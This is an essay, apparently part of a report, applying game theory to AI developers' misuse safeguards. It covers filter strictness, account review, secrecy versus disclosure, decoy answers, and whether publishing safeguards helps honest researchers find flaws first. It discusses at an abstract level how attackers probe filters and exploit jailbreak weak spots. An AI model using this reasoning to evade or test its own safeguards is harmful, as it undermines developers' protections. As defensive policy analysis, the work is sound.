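Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of which equilibrium rational players would settle on selects the good one. Experimental evidence also favours the good equilibrium. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students in Berlin play a game with the same structure as the filter game, for small sums of money. With a signal that was right 99% of the time, 13 of 20 leaders chose the option equivalent to the strict filter in the first round, and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With a 90% signal, the number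 rose from 7 to 14. In a longer session with the 90% signal, it rose from 3 of 11 in the first round to 9 of 11 in the tenth.

The followers tended to believe the signal. When it indicated the "strict" option, only 7.5% of them responded as Bagwell's equilibrium predicts. Leaders took a few rounds to learn that followers behaved this way. People trying to misuse a model may be more suspicious than economics students, but few of them seem likely to disregard what they see because they have worked out the equilibrium.

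Suppose some attackers act on the test result, making an attempt after "light" and staying away after "strict", while the rest always attempt. The strict filter is then better for the developer if more than about 17% of attackers act on the result. Against these attackers, the developer loses 3.06 with the strict filter and 7.92 with the light one. Against the others, it loses 9 with the strict filter and 8 with the light one.

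Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, make a related objection to Bagwell's result. A follower ignores the signal only if it is certain what the leader did, and people are rarely certain about someone they haven't observed. In the filter game, suppose attackers think that slightly more than 1% of developers would use the strict filter regardless of their payoffs. A "strict" result is then more likely to be right than wrong, so attackers stay away after seeing one, and both bad equilibria disappear. If the test were only 90% accurate, attackers would have to think this of more than 10% of developers.

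A developer can also avoid the problem by publishing its probabilities and binding itself to them. If attackers know that it is strict 99% of the time, they have no reason to attempt misuse even after a "light" result, given the usual assumption about ties. The developer then loses 0.99 × 3 = 2.97. A less accurate test, which is dangerous for the developer when attackers have only the test to go on, now helps it. If the test is right 90% of the time, the developer needs to be strict only 90% of the time, and it loses 2.7.

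### Attackers who must pay to look

Sometimes an attacker can get a perfect view only by accepting a loss, such as a banned account. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe a 2004 result by Vardy about a game in which the follower must pay to see the leader's move. Any payment, however small, removes the leader's advantage in every equilibrium where neither player randomizes. A follower who is sure of the leader's choice won't pay to see it, so the leader has no reason to choose differently than it would if its move were secret.

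Morgan and Vardy went further in *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), showing that in many standard games, including models of competing firms, a small cost of looking gives the same equilibrium payoffs as no observation at all. They also found that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational, for example if they sometimes choose a slightly worse option by mistake.

The filter game, with only two options for each side, still has a better mixed equilibrium. Suppose looking lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.05. The developer uses the strict filter 95% of the time. The attacker looks three-eighths of the time, makes an attempt if it finds the light filter, and otherwise stays away. Looking finds the light filter 5% of the time, which is just often enough to offset the 0.05. The developer loses 3 with the strict filter and 8 × 3/8 = 3 with the light one, so it also has no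 reason to change. Its loss is the same as it would be if looking didn't lower the attacker's payoff. But the light filter with certain attempts is also still an equilibrium, so the developer's loss again depends on what attackers expect.

### Attackers who may not be watching

A developer that publishes its policy may not know who has read it. In *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*, Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011) return to the model of a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching, and solve it for games where the Nash and Stackelberg strategies differ.

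In their example, the leader chooses between two actions. If the follower is certain to see the leader's probabilities, the leader can commit to taking one action eight-ninths of the time and get a payoff of about 9.1. The game is symmetrical, so the leader can favour either action. If the follower sees nothing, the leader's payoff is 0.5.

Suppose the follower sees the leader's probabilities 99% of the time. If the leader always favoured the same action, a follower who couldn't see the probabilities would come to expect it. The leader could then do better against that follower by favouring the other action, and no worse against one who could see. In the only equilibrium, the leader flips a coin to decide which action to favour, then commits to taking that action with probability eight-ninths. So even a 1% chance that its policy goes unseen can require a developer to choose the policy itself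 at random, as well as the action it takes under that policy. Korzhyk and colleagues give an algorithm that solves such games exactly in a finite number of steps, but it needs an estimate of how likely the follower is to see the probabilities.

In the filter game, the developer needs only a rough estimate of the share of attackers who see its policy. Suppose it publishes and commits to a mixture that uses the strict filter just over half the time. Attackers who see the policy stay away, and the developer loses about 1.5. In the worst case, all the others attack, and it loses about 8.5. Using the light filter for everyone loses 8, so the published mixture is better if more than about one attacker in 14 sees it.

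Attackers may also see only part of a policy. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies games in which the attacker can observe only some aspects of the defender's actions. A company would be playing such a game if it showed that it had paid for its reviews in advance but kept the reviews themselves secret.

### Attackers who have seen a few cases

An attacker who has never seen a policy might try to infer it from what happened to other people. An and colleagues designed methods for a defender facing such an attacker in two papers, from 2012 and 2013. *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) summarises both. In the 2012 paper, the attacker starts with beliefs about the defender's strategy and updates them after each observation, and the defender knows exactly how many observations there will be. The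 2013 paper doesn't assume that the defender knows this number. Its attacker decides when to stop observing, and each observation lowers the attacker's overall payoff.

Blum and colleagues asked how much a defender would lose by ignoring these limits and planning for an attacker who knows everything. They assumed a zero-sum security game and an attacker who takes the observed frequencies at face value. If the attacker sees reviews of fraud on two days out of three, it believes the rate is two-thirds.

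The review team that divides its time between fraud and malware fits these assumptions in the zero-sum version of the game. A developer that plans for a fully informed attacker spends 37.5% of days on fraud and loses 3.75, whatever the attacker has seen and whichever kind of misuse it tries. If the developer knew that the attacker had seen exactly two days, it would do best to spend about 29% of days on fraud and would lose about 3.59, only 0.16 less.

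Their general bound uses payoffs scaled to run from −1 to 1. With *m* resources that can each cover at most *d* targets, and an attacker with *k* observations, the most a defender can lose by planning for a fully informed attacker is

2√(ln(*mdk* + 1)/*k*) + 2/(*mdk* + 1).

The proof has two main steps. First, with many observations, the frequencies the attacker sees are probably close to the true ones, so the defender has little error to exploit. Second, *k* observations can show cover on at most *mdk* targets, so at least one of the *mdk* + 1 most tempting targets looks unguarded. The attacker will never choose a target less tempting than these, so the total number of targets doesn't appear in the bound.

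For one team that covers one target at a time, the bound is 0.45 after 100 observations and 0.17 after 1,000. These are about 22% and 8% of the full range of payoffs, so "almost optimal" overstates the result unless the attacker makes a great many observations. Blum and colleagues also show that no bound could shrink much faster as observations accumulate. If resources cover very many targets compared with the number of observations, the loss can be close to a quarter of the range. For an attacker with five observations, this can happen once the defender can cover 126 targets at a time, which a patrol can't do but an automated filter might.

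The result also fails outside zero-sum games. Blum and colleagues construct a game in which the loss stays close to a quarter of the range even when the attacker has many observations. *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* (2011) reports that earlier security-game strategies performed poorly when the attacker's observations or the defender's execution were noisy.

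The account-review game shows how this could affect a developer that relies on deterrence. Suppose the developer reviews 21% of accounts, just above the 20% needed, but attackers judge the rate only from what happened to ten other accounts. About 35% of attackers will see fewer than two reviews, conclude that the rate is below 20%, and make an attempt. The developer then loses about 3.1 instead of 0.21. Its best rate against these attackers is about 50%, which reduces its loss to a little under 0.6. If attackers had seen 100 accounts, a rate of 30% would bring the loss below 0.4. A developer that can make its published rate believable can therefore deter the same people with far fewer reviews.

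People may also misread probabilities in predictable ways. Pita, Tambe and colleagues (2010) had 218 people play 2,960 games under four levels of observability. The defender earned significantly more than with existing methods when its strategy allowed for both human error and anchoring, a tendency to stay close to an initial guess.

### Mixed policies and small mistakes

A 21% review rate is fragile because it leaves the attacker almost indifferent between making an attempt and staying away. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) show in *Pure or Unstable* that this fragility is a general feature of the best mixed commitments. They call a commitment unstable if the follower has another equally good response that leaves the leader worse off.

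Their main theorem applies to any finite game between one leader and one follower in which the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. With probability one, the leader has a single best commitment, which is either a definite choice or an unstable mixture. If the follower's payoffs are random too, the definite choices are all stable.

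If the leader could adjust its mixture without changing the follower's response, it could almost always gain by moving in one direction or the other. Its best mixture is therefore almost always one that leaves the follower indifferent between two responses. The leader would be equally well off under both only by coincidence. In the filter game, for example, a developer using a half-and-half mixture loses 1.5 if the attacker stays away and 8.5 if it makes an attempt.

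Bulinski and colleagues also show that such gaps are rarely tiny when the leader's payoffs are drawn from a wide range. The chance that the best commitment is a mixture with a gap below a given size is at most proportional to that size divided by the width of the range.

Zero-sum games are an exception, because two responses that are equally good for the attacker are also equally bad for the defender. The split between fraud and malware is therefore stable in the zero-sum version of the game. Real games aren't drawn at random, so "with probability one" doesn't mean every developer's game will have this problem.

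The theorem gives developers reason to be wary of the exact optimum, but it doesn't show that they should avoid randomising. In almost all games, including the account-review game, the leader can move slightly past the threshold and lose very little. To allow for attackers' small errors, Bulinski and colleagues recommend planning for any response that is nearly as good for the follower as its best one, though they caution that current methods for doing this don't scale to large games.

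If attackers in the filter game might accept an expected loss of up to 0.2 compared with staying away, the developer needs to use the strict filter just over 60% of the time and loses about 1.8. If they might accept an expected loss of almost 1, the developer needs to use it nearly all the time and loses almost 3. Randomising then reduces the developer's loss so little that it might as well give everyone the strict filter.

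## When does hiding or disguising a safeguard help the developer?

In the games so far, attackers were sometimes unsure which safeguard they faced, but they always knew how well each one worked. In practice, the developer usually knows more than attackers about how well its safeguards work. It has tested its filter against jailbreaks it hasn't published, and it knows how many reviewers it employs. Game theorists call such knowledge private information. A developer that has it can prove how strong its safeguards are, keep quiet, or make them look stronger or weaker than they are.

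### What attackers infer from a message

Theorists model the choice to hide or disguise a safeguard as a signalling game. A sender with private information, called its type, sends a message, which can be a published test result, a visible purchase or silence. A receiver sees the message, revises its beliefs about the sender's type and acts. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) describes the usual solution, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each side does the best it can given its beliefs, and the receiver uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, to form beliefs consistent with the sender's strategy.

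Suppose half of all developers have strong safeguards and half have weak ones. If those with strong safeguards always publish their test results and the others never do, an attacker who finds no results must conclude that the developer's safeguards are weak. If nobody publishes, the attacker learns nothing from finding no results and still puts the chance of weak safeguards at 50%. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the attacker should believe after a message that no developer was expected to send, so the modeller has to assume a belief.

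### A hidden second patrol

*Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) studies a defender that can disguise some of its resources, as police do with plainclothes officers. The defender can appear to have fewer resources than it has, but not more.

In one example, a police station has one or two patrol units, with equal probability, and three districts to protect. An attacker gains 12 in district A or B, or 2 in district C, if the district has no patrol, and nothing if it has one. The police lose whatever the attacker gains.

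Suppose first that the police reveal how many units they have and how they divide them. With one unit, they cover A and B half the time each and lose 6. With two, they cover A and B seven-eighths of the time each and C a quarter of the time. All three districts are then worth 1.5 to the attacker, so the police lose 1.5. Their average loss across the two cases is 3.75.

Now suppose the police always show one unit, whether they have one or two. When they have one, they divide it between A and B as before. When they have two, they cover A and B all the time. The attacker can work out both plans but doesn't know which is in use today. On average, A and B are covered 75% of the time, so an attack there is worth 3, more than the 2 available in C, and the attacker goes to A or B. The police still lose 6 when they have one unit but lose nothing when they have two, so their average loss falls to 3.

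The ranking reverses if the police gain 8 from catching the attacker in C. When the police show both units, the attacker is indifferent between the districts and, under the usual assumption about ties, chooses C. The police then get 0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 2 = 0.5, compared with 0 if they hide the second unit. Openness helps here because it lets the police steer the attacker to the district where they would prefer an attack.

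Guo and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game, a defender that can disguise its resources does at least as well in every equilibrium as one that commits publicly, however many resources it has. They also prove that if the defender would guard the same list of targets with any possible number of resources, there is an equilibrium in which hiding the number does no better than public commitment, and may do worse. This second result holds whether or not the game is zero-sum. Hiding a small difference in strength is therefore unlikely to help much.

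They also compared the two approaches in random games with 20 targets and between one and eight resources. They varied how opposed the two sides' interests were on a scale from 0 (unrelated payoffs) to 1 (a zero-sum game). The defender's average payoff was higher with secrecy when this value was above about 0.93, and higher with commitment when it was below.

Guo and colleagues think most security problems are close enough to zero-sum for secrecy to be useful. That seems less likely for AI misuse, where honest users bear some of the burden of safeguards and successful deterrence spares both sides a loss. Their model also assumes that the attacker always attacks something, so it leaves out deterrence, the main benefit of showing strength. The result fits a developer that hides how many review teams it has from determined attackers, but it has little bearing on attackers who might give up.

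### Protection that reveals a weak spot

A developer that publishes nothing can still reveal where it is vulnerable by what it protects. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) analyses a defender that knows which of its sites are vulnerable and must allocate resources before an attacker decides where to strike. Extra protection makes a vulnerable site safer, but it may also reveal to the attacker that the site is vulnerable.

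Suppose attackers expect 40% of jailbreaks to succeed on each of two topics, so they divide their attempts equally. They are right about the second topic, but 60% succeed on the first, which makes the average success rate 50%. The developer then visibly strengthens its filter on the first topic and cuts the success rate there to 50%. If attackers correctly infer that this topic is still the weaker one, they will all move to it and half of their attempts will still succeed, so the developer will have paid for a stronger filter without lowering the overall success rate.

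The developer would do better to strengthen both filters by 5 percentage points. The success rates would then be 55% and 35%, attackers would learn nothing, and the average success rate would fall to 45%. Powell found an equilibrium of this kind, in which the defender ignores differences in vulnerability when it allocates protection. Game theorists call this pooling, because defenders with different private information behave alike.

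AI developers could face the same problem when they choose which topics to filter. Anthropic's first stronger filters for Claude Opus 4 covered only biological weapons. That choice revealed to attackers where the company thought the model might be most dangerous, but not where the filters were weak, and the company had already published its general concern.

### Reasons to hide or mislead

*Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) models a defender that can disclose its allocation truthfully, disclose it falsely, or say nothing. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) extends this work to repeated attacks.

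Their work suggests that truthful disclosure is at least as good as secrecy or deception if it costs no more and the attacker already knows everything about the defender except its latest choice. This changes when the defender has other private information. It may then want to resemble a defender that is less attractive to attack, such as one with less valuable assets or better defences, or to distinguish itself from a more attractive target. For example, a developer with a mediocre filter has a reason to publish no more about it than a developer with an excellent filter would.

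How long such a disguise lasts depends on what attackers discover. Zhuang and colleagues show that if the attacker learns after each period what the defender did, the defender can benefit from deception only once, because the attacker compares the claim with the actual defence and works out which type of defender it faces. Deception can last longer if past defences remain hidden. A false claim about a filter's strictness might therefore survive a few days of testing, while one about the number of reviewers could last for years.

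A defender may also benefit from secrecy when it has misjudged the attacker. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015), in *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System*, find that a government that moves first may overspend on high-value targets if terrorists value targets much more than it thinks. If terrorists value targets much less than it thinks, the government may suffer more damage because it has left low-value targets undefended. Committing in public helps most when the defender knows what the attacker wants.

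### When silence marks the weak

Developers with strong safeguards have a reason to prove that their safeguards are strong, because attackers may then choose not to target them. But once they have done so, attackers can infer that developers who offer no proof have weak safeguards. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this makes defenders worse off on average.

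In the paper, an AI adviser that wants to help the defender knows how strong it is and can publish proof. A developer that can publish a trustworthy test result is in much the same position. The attacker's payoffs in the top row below are each 2 lower than in the paper, so that staying away is worth 0 in both rows. This doesn't change any decision.

| | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
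| Strong developer | 0, −4 | 2, −1 | 3, 0 |
| Weak developer | −10, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

If the attacker thinks strong and weak developers are equally likely, a major attack is worth (−4 + 3)/2 = −0.5, a minor attack is worth (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5, and staying away is worth 0. The attacker therefore makes a minor attack, and the developer gets 2 whether it is strong or weak.

If developers can prove their strength, a strong developer does so and the attacker stays away, which raises that developer's payoff to 3. The attacker concludes that a developer who offers no proof is weak and launches a major attack, so a weak developer gets −10. The average developer payoff falls from 2 to 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−10) = −3.5.

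Before learning how strong they were, all developers would have preferred a binding promise to stay silent, which would restore the payoff of 2. Without one, each developer that turns out to be strong gains 1 by speaking up. Mattsson and colleagues point out that the example can therefore be read as showing the value of commitment.

Disclosure does less damage when attackers already treat every developer as weak. With the same payoffs, if fewer than a quarter of developers are strong, attackers who can't tell which ones are strong make major attacks on all of them. Letting strong developers prove their strength then helps them and leaves the weak ones no worse off.

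Silence is also less of a sign of weak safeguards if developers have other reasons for it. Suppose slightly more than a third of strong developers publish nothing because they want to protect trade secrets. More than a quarter of the silent developers are then strong, so attackers make only minor attacks on silent developers. The average payoff is about 2.33, better than if every developer published or none did. Rules that let developers redact safety documents may give weak developers some of the same protection.

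### Revealing only part of what you know

A deliberately imprecise test can do better still. Suppose an auditor passes 80% of strong developers and 40% of weak ones, and attackers know these rates. Two-thirds of the developers that pass are then strong, which is just enough to make attackers stay away. A quarter of those that fail are strong, which is just enough to prevent a major attack. The 60% that pass get 3 and the 40% that fail get 2, so the average is 2.6. In practice, the auditor would need a margin at both thresholds, and customers would have to accept that a third of the developers that passed had weak safeguards.

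Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*, show how a defender can use the same idea case by case. Suppose an airline authority has 9 air marshals for 20 identical flights, so it covers each flight 45% of the time. An attacker gains 1 on an uncovered flight and loses 1 on a covered one, so he expects to gain 0.1 from an attack. The authority loses 2 if the attacked flight is uncovered and gains 1 if it is covered, so it expects to lose 0.65. One more marshal would remove the attacker's reason to attack.

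The authority can get most of this benefit from an announcement. The captain says that a marshal is on board on every covered flight and on nine-elevenths of the uncovered ones. Half of the flights with an announcement have a marshal, so attacking one is worth 0 on average to the attacker, who stays away. The other 10% of flights have no announcement and no marshal. The attacker targets these, and the authority's expected loss falls to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The attacker's expected gain is still 0.1, so the authority does better without making the attacker worse off.

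Let *h* be the defender's loss from an uncovered attack and *r* its gain from a covered one. Let *g* be the attacker's gain from an uncovered attack and *l* its loss from a covered one. If the attacker would otherwise attack, announcements help exactly when *h* × *l* is greater than *r* × *g*. In the flight example, *h* × *l* is 2 and *r* × *g* is 1, so announcements help. In a zero-sum game the two products are equal, so they don't. The condition seems likely to hold for AI misuse, since a serious misuse can harm the public far more than it benefits the attacker, and a prison sentence hurts the attacker more than it benefits the developer.

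In the account-review game, an announcement could reduce the losses of a developer with too few staff. Suppose the developer can review only 10% of accounts. An attempt is then worth 1 to the attacker on average, so everyone who might misuse the model does so, and the developer loses 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.3. If it instead shows a warning to every account under review and to four-ninths of the others, half of all accounts see the warning. A fifth of those are under review, which is just enough to deter their owners. Attackers who see no warning still go ahead, so the developer loses 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.1.

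The captain's announcement is false on half of the flights where passengers hear it, but a warning worded to say that an account "may be under review" can be true for everyone who sees it. The developer has to stick to the published proportions. Once attackers believed the warning, the developer would gain by showing it to everybody, but attackers who expected this would ignore it. Xu and colleagues assume that the defender is bound to its rule and that attackers have no other way to tell which targets are covered.

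Partial disclosure can help even in a zero-sum game if the defender is also learning something. Mattsson and colleagues describe four equally likely situations. An informed defender can always win in two of them, and an informed attacker can always win in the other two. Telling both sides which situation they are in gives the defender a 50% chance of winning, as does telling them nothing. Telling them only when the situation favours the defender raises the chance to 75%.

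### Decoys and false weaknesses

A decoy makes a defence look weaker than it is. Computer security teams set up honeypots, which are fake systems that attract intruders and waste their time. Pawlick and colleagues describe a model by Carroll and Grosu in which a defender can disguise honeypots as real systems and real systems as honeypots. The defender never wants attackers to tell the two apart, so in equilibrium it reveals nothing or only part of the truth.

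Xu and colleagues' condition also covers decoys. If the attacker would otherwise stay away and *r* × *g* is greater than *h* × *l*, the defender gains by enticing an attack. This fits a fake target, because losing it does the defender little harm and an attack on it gives the defender a chance to catch the attacker.

For a language model, the decoy could be a harmless, useless answer that looks like the help the attacker wanted. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in its model, attackers misled about where a defence is weakest do no better than those who aren't.

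The benefit of sending fake answers depends on attackers being unable to check whether an answer is genuine. Suppose a filter catches 70% of an attacker's harmful requests. A genuine answer is worth 10 to the attacker, and acting on a fake one loses 5. If the filter refuses the requests it catches, any answer the attacker receives is genuine. If it sends fake answers instead, acting on an answer is worth an average of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so the attacker gives up, even if they know that the developer sends fakes.

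But if checking an answer reveals whether it is fake and reduces the attacker's payoff by 1, the attacker checks every answer and uses only the genuine ones, for an expected payoff of 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. The decoy is then little better than a refusal that takes time to recognize. An attacker can judge a fraudulent email by reading it and test code by running it. Decoys therefore seem most promising where checking an answer takes a long time or requires expertise that the attacker lacks.

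Honest users often can't check answers either. A researcher whose request is refused can rephrase it, appeal or look elsewhere, but one who receives a fake answer may rely on it. Anthropic's newer classifiers refuse 0.05% of real traffic. If a decoy replaced each refusal, 500 requests in every million would get a fake answer, and many of those requests would probably come from honest people. Wu and colleagues note that users could struggle to tell these answers from hallucinations, the false statements that models produce by mistake. Mattsson and colleagues add that commercial pressure discourages developers from deliberately limiting what honest users get, and that going too far could amount to manipulating them.

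Decoys would also complicate audits. An auditor who didn't know about them might record a fake answer as a safeguard failure, or conclude that the model was less capable than it is. The developer could tell auditors which answers were fake, but each additional person who knew could leak the information. Hiding a safeguard entirely also makes it harder for outside researchers to find its flaws.

### Conditions for secrecy and disclosure

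Secrecy or disguise is more likely to help the developer when:

- attackers will attack somewhere whatever they learn, so information only helps them choose where;
- the two sides' interests are almost directly opposed;
- visible protection would point to a weak spot;
- attackers currently give weak developers the benefit of the doubt, and exposure would hurt those developers far more than it would help strong ones;
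- attackers can't cheaply test the safeguard or check the model's answers.

Disclosure is more likely to help when:

- proof of strength would make attackers give up, or steer them towards something less harmful;
- attackers already assume that a silent developer is weak;
- the developer can prove what it says and is bound to the rule it publishes;
- attackers would soon discover the truth anyway;
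- the deception would fall mainly on honest users, or would undermine audits that the developer needs.

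## Does publication help honest researchers find flaws before attackers do?

Publishing a safeguard helps both honest researchers and attackers search for its flaws. It makes the safeguard safer if researchers then find and report more of the flaws before an attacker exploits them. Many computer security experts expect this to happen, and a game-theoretic model from October 2026 supports that expectation under certain conditions, only some of which AI safeguards meet.

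### Kerckhoffs's principle and security by obscurity

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy steals it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the idea as "The enemy knows the system being used". Only the key, a short piece of information, has to stay secret. Users can replace a key if it leaks, whereas replacing a whole cipher system is slow and expensive.

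The opposite approach, security by obscurity, relies mainly on attackers not knowing how the system works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that secrecy can make a well-built system harder to attack, because attackers first have to work out what they are facing. But they object to relying on it, because a developer that does so may feel safer than it is, and it loses the help of outsiders who would have found its mistakes. They don't conclude that developers should disclose every detail.

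In account review, the developer can redraw the secret list of accounts at any time, so the list works like a cryptographic key. A trained filter's weak spots don't work this way, because the developer may not know where they are.

### When openness helps both sides equally

*Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002) argues that making flaws easier or harder to find can affect attackers and defenders equally. In its model of software testing, testers find the obvious flaws early and the obscure ones late, so after *t* hours of testing and repair, the chance of finding another flaw in the next hour is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code.

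If *K* = 1 and an open system has been tested for 10,000 hours, attackers will find a new flaw about once every 10,000 hours. If the system is closed and each flaw is five times harder to find, the same testing is only as effective as 2,000 hours on the open system. More flaws remain, so someone with full access would find one every 2,000 hours. But attackers don't have full access, so they need five times as long, which is again 10,000 hours.

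Defenders gain an advantage if testers have better access than attackers. For example, if staff test the system with full access for 10,000 hours and the developer then closes it, attackers need about 50,000 hours to find each flaw. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* points out that this advantage soon disappears for ordinary commercial software, because tens of thousands of outside users without the source code eventually do most of the testing.

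The model also assumes that there are many independent flaws, that people find them at random, and that the developer repairs each one immediately. Anderson expected real systems to depart from these assumptions, and offered the theorem as a way to see which departures matter. For example, for about 20 years few people outside the payment industry examined the processors that protect cash machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The flaws were related, so finding one made the next easier to find. Jailbreaks may also be related if they exploit the same gap in a filter's training.

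### What attackers learn from an attempt

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) replaces the general question of openness with two narrower ones: how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: the information is already widely available | Open source: outside review improves the system |
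| Helps attackers a lot | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: weigh one effect against the other |

The answers depend largely on whether attackers can try repeatedly. Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first intruder, but anyone who sees this will walk round it and may tell others where it is. A hidden camera can keep working through many intrusions because intruders don't discover it by being filmed. Secrecy is therefore most useful when attackers can't repeat an attack, can't learn from it, or can't share what they learn.

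A filter that refuses requests is more like the pit, and quiet account monitoring is more like the camera, as long as the developer doesn't reveal what led it to ban a user. Swire also suggests that a defender could keep filling in old pits and digging new ones at random, so that each attack is like a first attempt. Redrawing the review list has this effect, but retraining a filter would have it only if the filter's gaps moved.

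A developer may also want secrecy for reasons unrelated to attackers. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* separates the effect of disclosure on security from its effect on competition, where secrecy may protect a trade secret and openness may attract business. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a redaction was made for security or for competitive reasons.

### Two searchers and two systems

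Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask who searches where for flaws. Sunoo Park also co-wrote the 2025 paper on transparent AI, so the two papers are not independent endorsements of openness.

In their simplest model, two searchers each choose between an open system, which is free to examine, and a closed one, which costs *k* to examine. A good searcher reports a flaw so that the developer can repair it, and a bad one exploits or sells it. Finding a flaw is worth more to a bad searcher than to a good one, and neither searcher knows which type the other is. If they choose different systems, each is certain to find the flaw in their own. If they choose the same system, only one of them can find the flaw first, and the more skilled searcher is more likely to do so.

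Suppose winning is worth 10 to a bad searcher and 3 to a good one, and choosing the closed system reduces a searcher's payoff by *k* = 2. Let *c* be a searcher's chance of winning in the closed system and *o* their chance in the open one. A bad searcher prefers the closed system if 10*c* − 2 is more than 10*o*, which means that *c* must exceed *o* by more than 0.2. A good searcher prefers it if 3*c* − 2 is more than 3*o*, which requires a difference of more than about 0.67, so the closed system attracts bad searchers more easily.

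Suppose that one searcher in five is bad and that all are equally skilled, so that two people searching the same system each win half the time. If bad searchers choose the closed system and good ones choose the open system, a searcher's chance of winning is 0.9 in the closed system and 0.6 in the open one. A bad searcher gets 10 × 0.9 − 2 = 7 from the closed system and 6 from the open one. A good searcher gets 0.7 from the closed system and 1.8 from the open one. Neither would gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium.

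In the closed system, a bad searcher finds the flaw first whenever at least one of the two searchers is bad, which happens 36% of the time. In the open system, either a good searcher finds the flaw first or nobody finds it. The next table repeats the calculation for higher values of *k*, assuming that both searchers follow the same strategy.

| Cost of examining the closed system | Bad searchers who choose it | Bad searcher first, closed system | Bad searcher first, open system |
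|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 36% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 19% | 11% |
| 4.8 | 10% | 4% | 18% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

By Park and Park's Lemma 1, if finding a flaw is worth at least 2*k* to a bad searcher, whoever finds the flaw in the closed system is more likely to be bad than whoever finds it in the open system. Here that condition holds when *k* is at most 5. When *k* is 6, nobody examines the closed system, so obscurity fully protects it.

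Lemma 1 compares only systems in which someone finds a flaw. In the row for 4.8, everyone who finds the closed system's flaw is bad, as expected from the lemma. But hardly anyone looks, so the closed system is still much less likely to be attacked than the open one. With only two searchers, making a system hard to examine can be a good defence.

### Why many searchers change the result

Theorem 1 extends the model to an uncertain number of searchers. Each searcher's reward is the value of the system multiplied by a personal level of motivation, and bad searchers tend to be more motivated. Park and Park prove three things about every equilibrium:

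- (a) If someone finds a flaw, that person is more likely to be good in the open system than in the closed one.
- (b) If the average number of searchers is large enough, the overall probability that a good searcher gets there first is higher in the open system, even counting cases where nobody finds anything.
- (c) If the average number is large enough and very high motivation is sufficiently more common among bad searchers, the overall probability that a bad searcher gets there first is higher in the closed system.

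Part (c) requires that, above some level of motivation, the probability density of motivation among good searchers is at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of the density among bad searchers.

Parts (b) and (c) depend on crowding. As more people search the open system, each has a smaller chance of being first to find a flaw. The most motivated then find it worthwhile to search the closed system, and a larger share of them are bad. Eventually somebody almost certainly finds a flaw in each system, so the closed system loses the protection it had when nobody was searching it.

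The number of searchers needed can be small. With one bad searcher in five, Park and Park calculate upper bounds on this number that range from 6 to 4,303, depending on the other assumptions. Assumptions in the middle of their range give a bound of 16. The highest bound applies when the closed system is hard to examine, skill matters a lot, and good searchers are nearly as motivated as bad ones. A second theorem gives similar results for several open and closed systems of different values.

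The proof also assumes that at least some good searchers, however few, can examine the open system without spending effort or money, such as people who come across flaws by accident. If every searcher has to spend even a little, the result may fail when the number of searchers is very large, because crowding drives all but the most motivated away from both systems and the mix of good and bad searchers becomes the same in each. Park and Park still expect the open system to be safer with realistic numbers of searchers, but they give only an informal argument.

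Their measure of security also assumes that the developer repairs any flaw a good searcher reports. In the example with *k* = 2, a good searcher finds the open system's flaw 96% of the time. If attackers exploited every reported flaw left unrepaired, the developer would have to repair more than 62.5% of reported flaws for the open system to suffer fewer attacks than the closed one.

Park and Park note that AI tools now find software flaws faster than people can verify and repair them. They suggest that this backlog would strengthen their result, because good searchers would gain less from reporting flaws that nobody fixes, which would widen the gap in motivation between good and bad searchers. But the backlog would also make each report less useful, and their model leaves out what happens after someone finds a flaw.

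### Do AI safeguards fit the model?

A popular AI model probably attracts enough people to satisfy most of these bounds. It is less clear that honest researchers can examine it without penalty. Testing a hosted model's filters means sending the kind of requests that get accounts banned. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage research into their flaws, and that developers have told some researchers to remove parts of their findings. A company can therefore publish a long description of a safeguard and still make the safeguard difficult or risky to examine.

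Park and Park count a promise not to sue honest researchers, or an offer to pay them, as part of openness. A bug bounty pays people for reporting flaws, and one with good terms also promises not to sue them. A bounty can also reduce the difference in motivation between good and bad searchers. If it raised the good searcher's reward from 3 to 10 in the two-person example, both searchers would make the same choices.

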